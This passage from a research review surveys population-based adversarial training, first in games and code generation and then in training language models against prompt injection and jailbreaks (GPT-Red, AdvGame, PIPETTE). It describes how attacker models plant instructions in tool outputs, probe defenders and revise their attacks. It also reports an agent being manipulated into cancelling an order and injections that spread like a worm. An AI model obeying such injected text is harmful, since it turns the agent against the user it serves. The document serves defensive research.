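Plan X is slightly better if Red can always put the flag far away, but minimizing regret makes more sense if the location might change in ways that Blue cannot predict and that do not always favour Red. Aggarwal and How also assume that unlikely locations stay unlikely. In their experiments, the probability of the left corridor could rise to at most 15 per cent, while the other two probabilities could change freely.

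They build this into double oracle by recording a separate payoff for each flag location. To train a new blue policy, they add another opponent, Nature, who sets the probabilities of the locations so as to maximize Blue's regret. Blue trains against those probabilities for a while, Nature updates them, and the cycle repeats. With the probabilities fixed, Blue's average regret is

Σ over locations θ of q(θ) × [best score at θ − Blue's score at θ]

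where q(θ) is the probability of location θ. Blue cannot change the first term in the brackets, so minimizing regret is the same as maximizing its average score, and ordinary reinforcement learning can do that.

The loop provably reaches the intended solution in a finite game with exact responses, but the proof requires the true best score at each location. The researchers instead use the best score their stored policies can achieve, which may be too low.

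The experiment covered only half of one round. Blue trained against three fixed mixtures of red policies, and Red did not respond. Over 24 repetitions, minimizing regret lowered Blue's worst-case regret by 0.15 to 0.18 compared with training on the usual probabilities. This reduction is equivalent to 7 to 9 percentage points in the chance of capturing the flag. Blue's average score barely changed.

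In one repetition, the regret method produced a mixture of three saved policies, which Blue would play 37, 35 and 28 per cent of the time. The mixture's worst-case regret was 0.33, compared with about 0.78 for the policy trained on the usual probabilities. A version that put no limit on the left corridor had the highest worst-case regret, 1.15, because it spent almost all its training on that unlikely location.

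Maximizing the worst score, with the same 15 per cent limit, left Blue with about as little regret as minimizing regret did, so Aggarwal and How designed a second map where the middle flag was harder to reach and the right flag was easier. At first, the regret method gave the right flag 85 per cent of the weight, and the worst-score method gave the middle flag 85 per cent. Each method then did better on its own measure, by 0.065 for regret and 0.044 for the worst score. The choice between them therefore matters mainly when some locations are much harder than others.

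*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) uses double oracle to decide what each defender is allowed to see. All the defenders follow the same fixed rule, such as chasing the nearest attacker, but hiding part of the map from one of them can make it guard a different route. A neural network proposes what to hide, and the attackers choose from a fixed list of simple strategies.

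At equilibrium, the expected number of captured flags fell from 1 to 0 on a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a street map with 200 locations. Zero is the best possible result, but it holds only against the strategies on the list. An attacker who learned which parts of the map each defender could not see might still get through.

### Generating mazes and driving tests

An opponent that writes programs has far more freedom than one that picks from a list. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.2 to write Python code for both the policies and the environments that test them. The environments are mazes with locked doors, flat areas with obstacles, and city streets in the driving simulator CARLA.

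In each round, the model writes several new versions of the latest policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. The system then runs every stored policy in every stored environment and computes the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate. Next, the model writes several new environments, and the system keeps the one in which that mixture does worst. The proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium does not apply to this method, because double oracle chooses each new policy against a mixture of environments and this method uses only the newest one.

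The environment designer aims to make policies fail, so its best move would be to build a maze with no exit. Policies would learn nothing from such a maze, just as they learn nothing from the saboteurs in Overcooked. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore make the designer use ready-made functions that keep every environment solvable, though this also limits what it can invent. They suggest regret, which is zero in an impossible maze, as a more principled solution.

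The environments became steadily harder, and the newest policy sometimes failed in earlier ones. The mixture avoided most of this forgetting. It helped less in environments from outside the training process:

| Test | Newest policy | All policies equally | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
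| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The three mazes were easier than those in training, so they could not show a difference in performance between the mixture and the newest policy. The mixture did better at driving, but the results come from only two training runs.

The sequence of environments seems to have mattered more. When the researchers asked the model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, it failed every time, even after repeated revisions.

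### Generating hard problems for solvers

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, apply PSRO to programs that solve planning problems. In their method, ASRO, one population consists of solvers and the other of generators, which are programs that produce random problems of a particular kind. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes both. A solver's score on a problem is

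(cost of its solution − reference cost) / reference cost

where the reference cost is the best possible or a good estimate of it. Solvers try to lower the average of this gap and generators try to raise it. The gap is a form of regret, so generators have to find problems that a better solver could have handled.

In bin packing, the solver must put items into as few bins as possible without knowing what comes next. One generator produced items that looked easy to pack at first but left many small, unusable spaces. To counter this, the next solver accounted for the useful space each choice would leave, as well as how well the item fitted.

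Ke and colleagues compared ASRO with EoH, which uses the same kind of program search but trains solvers on a fixed type of problem. The table gives the average percentage gap on some of their tests. The other two tasks are finding the shortest tour of a set of cities and planning delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity.

| Task | Test problems | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Same type as EoH's training | 1.56 | 1.20 |
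| Bin packing | Hard set, random order | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Bin packing | Hard set, smallest items first | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| City tour | 100 randomly placed cities | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| City tour | Up to 200 cities | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| City tour | More than 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Delivery routes | Set A, fairly regular | 20.19 | 16.85 |
| Delivery routes | Set X, varied | 25.71 | 13.65 |

ASRO did better than EoH even on the type of problem EoH had trained on. Most of the other test problems come from public collections, so the results on them also show some robustness to problems that the generators did not produce. On the city tours, ASRO cut the gap by 73 per cent for up to 200 cities but only 29 per cent for more than 1,000.

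Storing old programs contributed to these gains. A version that kept only the newest solver and generator produced better solvers than EoH but worse ones than ASRO, especially on tours of many cities. Training on a fixed but more varied set of problems also helped less than ASRO did. ASRO needs more computation per round, but it still did better than EoH given the same amount of time.

The solvers are still far from the best available for delivery routes, with average gaps of 10 to 29 per cent across the test sets. Each solver program only scores the options for the next customer to visit, and a fixed procedure builds the routes one stop at a time and never revises them. Harder training problems can improve the scoring but cannot change this procedure.

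## Language models trained in populations of attackers and defenders

In the last two methods, language models wrote the players' programs, but a language model can also be a player itself, with another language model as its opponent. Many language models now act as agents that read emails, search the web and run commands for a user. Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its developer's or user's instructions. The attack is direct if it arrives in a user's message, and indirect if it arrives in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to get harmful help that the model is supposed to refuse.

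Developers look for weaknesses in language models by red teaming, or attacking their own systems. A defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks can overfit to them and remain vulnerable to an opponent that adapts. Several groups therefore also train an attacker model, so that the attacks keep changing.

### Why the game is not zero-sum

An agent that refuses to read any email is safe from injections in emails, but it is also useless. The defender therefore has to finish the user's task as well as resist the attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use these rewards:

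| What the agent does | Attacker | Defender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the injection but abandons the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the total were always 1, the game would be equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change what that player should do. But in the middle row, the agent gives up and both sides do badly, so the total is not always 1 and the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply.

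### From populations to pairs of models

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied a population method to attacks on language models in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. Attackers and defenders converse over several turns, and the method searches for an approximate equilibrium between them. It also measures diversity to keep the attackers from all settling on the same approach.

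Self-RedTeam, a simpler 2025 method by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, has a single model play both attacker and defender in a zero-sum jailbreaking game. The researchers found that this produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, and a more robust defender than training one against a fixed attacker.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both features of that design, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, and that a model trained to be safe may refuse to write attacks. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models. For one of the two model families they tested, they had to start the attacker from a version with its refusals removed.

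Their objection to zero-sum rewards is that they make the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, much as an adversary in Overcooked can win by blocking the plates. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a more specific goal. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its meaning, and tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse:

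| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steer the user to safe information | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Give a helpful answer | Get the defender to avoid answering |

Gibberish achieves none of these goals. A judge model picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them. Another check rejects attacks that change the meaning of the request.

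In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, AdvGame produced a defender that was more helpful and harder to attack. Paulus and colleagues report that it resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. The method generates training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights, which keeps some influence from earlier versions without storing a population.

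### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The largest system of this kind is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training it together with a varied set of defenders. They call this self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are separate models. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a task, such as finding a document, and a defender to carry it out.
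2. Choose one place where the attacker may write, usually the output of a tool that the defender uses, and give the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. Let the attacker try messages on the defender, see how it reacts and revise them. The attacker then submits one final message.
4. Check that the message obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the message and let the defender continue from that point.
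6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished its task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Limiting where the attacker can write keeps the attacks realistic, because a real attacker might control the text of a web page but not the search tool that retrieved it. Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, so the range of attacks can grow as its models learn to do more kinds of tasks.

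The practice messages in step 3 are very important. In an experiment with an attacker that had no special training, revising one attack over successive queries worked better than using the same number of queries on unrelated attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which makes it the largest safety training run that any developer has documented.

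Wallace and colleagues tested the training method in smaller experiments on direct injections. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was also learning. Fixed attackers produced weaker defenders, even when they could practise. They also saved versions of both sides during training and played them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so there was little sign of the cycling and forgetting that affect self-play in rock-paper-scissors. When only the attacker trained, it got better at beating its own target but worse against other defenders.

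### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that including many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weakness.

Suppose an attacker meets two defenders equally often. Attack A always works on the first defender and never on the second, attack B does the reverse, and attack C works on either 60 per cent of the time. If the attacker cannot tell the defenders apart, it should always use C, because A and B each succeed only half the time. If it can probe the defender first, it can find out which one it faces and succeed every time with A or B. If it trained against only the first defender, A would always work and it would have no reason to learn B. The attacker therefore learns varied attacks only if it trains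 against different defenders and can probe them first.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight defenders. The attacks did not always transfer, which shows that GPT-Red had adapted to individual defenders.

This is good evidence that the attacks varied, but only indirect evidence that using many defenders makes the final model safer. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on attacks developed against a single defender and the other on attacks developed against nine, and compare how well they resist a new attacker. Wallace and colleagues do not report this comparison.

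### How the method differs from PSRO

GPT-Red's training uses many opponents, as PSRO does, but it doesn't fill in a payoff table, solve a restricted game or compute an equilibrium mixture to decide which defender to draw. It is closer to Vinitsky and colleagues' method for walking robots, which trained one controller against several adversaries that were learning at the same time.

PSRO also trains each response against a mixture of opponents without identifying the current opponent to the learner. GPT-Red can probe its opponent before committing to an attack, so one network can learn a separate response to each defender. *NeuPL* did something similar by giving its network a description of the opponents.

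GPT-Red trains against a population of defenders, but that population does not include the model that OpenAI releases. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, GPT-Red finished its own training and then generated attacks for training GPT-5.6. The released model trains mainly against this one attacker, which has to supply all the variety in the attacks itself.

Over several generations of models, OpenAI trained progressively stronger attackers and used their attacks on each new model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. This process resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, after which a new adversary could still beat the last victim.

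### What GPT-5.6's tests held out

Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training to test whether its resistance would generalise. The table covers their tests of indirect injection.

| Test | What GPT-5.6 had not trained on | Attacker | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks | The half of GPT-Red's attacks that had succeeded most often | GPT-Red | 50–89% |
| New datasets | One set of tasks from each area, such as web search | GPT-Red | 50–89% |
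| Coding | All tasks in which an agent works on software | GPT-Red | 50–89% |
| Red-teaming exercise | The scenarios and the attacker's goals | GPT-Red, with practice | Over 96% |
| Human attacks | Attacks from a public competition in 2025 | People | 100% |

The range from 50 to 89 per cent covers the first three rows. In the first row, GPT-5.6 had not trained on the individual attacks tested, but it had seen the attacker's general style because it had trained on the weaker half of the attacks. The next two rows also change the task. These tests are deliberately difficult, so the figures do not estimate how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Grading errors also prevent any model from reaching 100 per cent on some tests.

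The red-teaming exercise takes its scenarios from a competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The security company Gray Swan led the work, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes took part. GPT-Red could practise on each model before attacking it. Its success rate fell with each generation from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran the models without the additional safeguards used in its products, so the success rate is higher than it would be in normal use.

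GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing in four of the five rows. It is a strong attacker, succeeding in 84 per cent of the competition's scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for people. Part of that lead came from practice, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could practise. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also made a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

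But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 by practising during the exercise, but its weights stayed the same. As with the ring attacks on KataGo, a stricter test would continue training GPT-Red against a frozen copy of GPT-5.6.

People wrote the attacks in the last row independently of GPT-Red, but they wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. A perfect score shows that the model resists known attacks, which is easier than resisting a person who can see what failed and try again.

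The results for direct injection have similar limits. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent of one kind of direct attack, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1. Automated attackers from OpenAI's training runs supplied five of the six sets of direct attacks, and the sixth came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack and defend prompts. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, so the comparison does not measure how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused.

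### Tests by outside attackers

The best outside comparison is a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and covers coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results published with the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, 20.8 per cent against GPT-5.5, and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, the lowest rate.

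The near tie between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 fits poorly with the steady improvement in OpenAI's exercise. Which GPT-5.6 model is safest also depends on the test. In the next table, the top row comes from OpenAI's original *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and covers known attacks on search and other tools. The middle row comes from an August update to the card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

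| Successful attacks | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known attacks | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red, average per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Luna, the smallest model, did best against GPT-Red and worst in the other two tests. This may be because training on GPT-Red's attacks protects a model better against GPT-Red than against other attackers. That would be the same kind of overfitting that Lanctot and colleagues found in agents that trained together.

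Part of the disagreement may also come from differences in what the tests measure. In the outside benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, close to OpenAI's figure of 3.77 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 38 per cent of cases (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate was only 20 per cent, so the successes must cluster in cases where Sol is especially weak. Training could make Sol somewhat less weak in those cases, which would lower the average success rate without reducing the number of cases in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

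The benchmark also includes attacks through a computer's screen, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training with images. Anthropic helped design a test on which its own models outperformed a competitor's. The outside figures are a reason to doubt that GPT-5.6 improved much against attackers in general, but they are not conclusive.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that persistent attackers can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Results also depend on the agent. Simon Willison describes a test in which outsiders made about 6,000 attempts to get a Claude Opus 4.6 agent to reveal a secret, and all failed. The agent had been explicitly instructed not to reveal secrets in response to anything in an email. Willison concludes that training by the large developers has made prompt injection much harder, but he still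 advises against using such agents where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

OpenAI has continued to use GPT-Red since the summer, and in September 2026 it disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that spread like a computer worm, because the agents that read them copied them into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that this happened only in simulations and that OpenAI plans to train future models against it. The GPT-5.6 exercise could not have measured such spreading because it tested one agent at a time.

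In October, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99 per cent of direct and 97.13 per cent of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the indirect test was the same one used for GPT-5.6 Sol, the attackers' success rate fell from 3.77 to 2.87 per cent. Both rates are based on OpenAI's own figures.

### When a more successful attacker trains a weaker defender

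He and colleagues tested the assumption behind all this work that a more successful attacker provides better training for a defender. They compared two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, with a new one from their own method, PIPETTE. Each attacker trained against a frozen model on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. The researchers then trained the model on the successful attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by teaching it to imitate its own behaviour on clean inputs.

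Finally, each defender faced three kinds of attack not used in its training, on 40 combinations from a different benchmark. The table gives the highest of the three success rates. "Attacker's success" is the share of training combinations in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model and measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacker's success | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
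| – worst attack after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| – worst attack after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: attacker's success | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| – worst attack after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| – worst attack after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith was the more successful of the two older attackers on both models, but it led to a weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. With 40 test combinations, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so two of the four differences between the older methods amount to a single combination, and a third to two. Only the fourth, between 27.5 and 47.5 per cent, is large. The results show that a more successful attacker does not always produce a better defender, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

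He and colleagues suggest that the older attackers kept applying a few strategies to more and more tasks. Both methods reward variety, but they measure it by the text of the attack, so an attacker can earn the reward by rewording the same strategy.

PIPETTE measures variety by strategy instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and an algorithm breaks the descriptions down into a dictionary of recurring strategies. A grader then estimates how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, as a score E between 0 and 1. The attacker's bonus is

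success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the dictionary explains at 0.9 earns a bonus of only 0.1, while a successful attack with an entirely new strategy earns 1. A failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is. This avoids the problem with twig, the useless addition to rock-paper-scissors that earned a large diversity bonus for losing in a new way.

The dictionary keeps old strategies when it adds new ones, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier strategy. In this respect it serves the same purpose as a stored population, although it holds descriptions of strategies instead of old attackers. PIPETTE also trains its attacker against only one frozen defender, which suggests that a suitable reward can replace some of the variety that GPT-Red gets from many defenders.

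PIPETTE's attacker collected the most attacks, so their number as well as their variety may partly explain the better defenders in the table. But the dictionaries built from its attacks explained one family of unseen attacks much better than those built from RL-Hammer's, scoring about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B compared with about 0.20.

Imitation made the models hardest to attack but less useful. Training Llama-8B to imitate responses to PIPETTE's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2 to 29.9 per cent. The complete method replaces imitation with reinforcement learning that rewards individual words. The researchers know where the injection is during training, so they can compute how probable each word of the agent's response would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and if it had been told to follow it. Words that are more probable in the first case get a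 higher reward. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41.2 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before defensive training.

He and colleagues then attacked the finished defenders with two search methods that revise their messages after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts. The stronger search succeeded in 70 per cent of cases against an undefended model with 27 billion parameters. PIPETTE reduced this to 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for SecOPD, an earlier defence for the same model. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate fell from 92.5 to 10 per cent.

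These tests are stricter than replaying old attacks, because the attacker can adapt to the finished defender. But a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and its instructions were not specific to PIPETTE. An attacker as capable as GPT-Red, trained against the finished defender, might find many more flaws.
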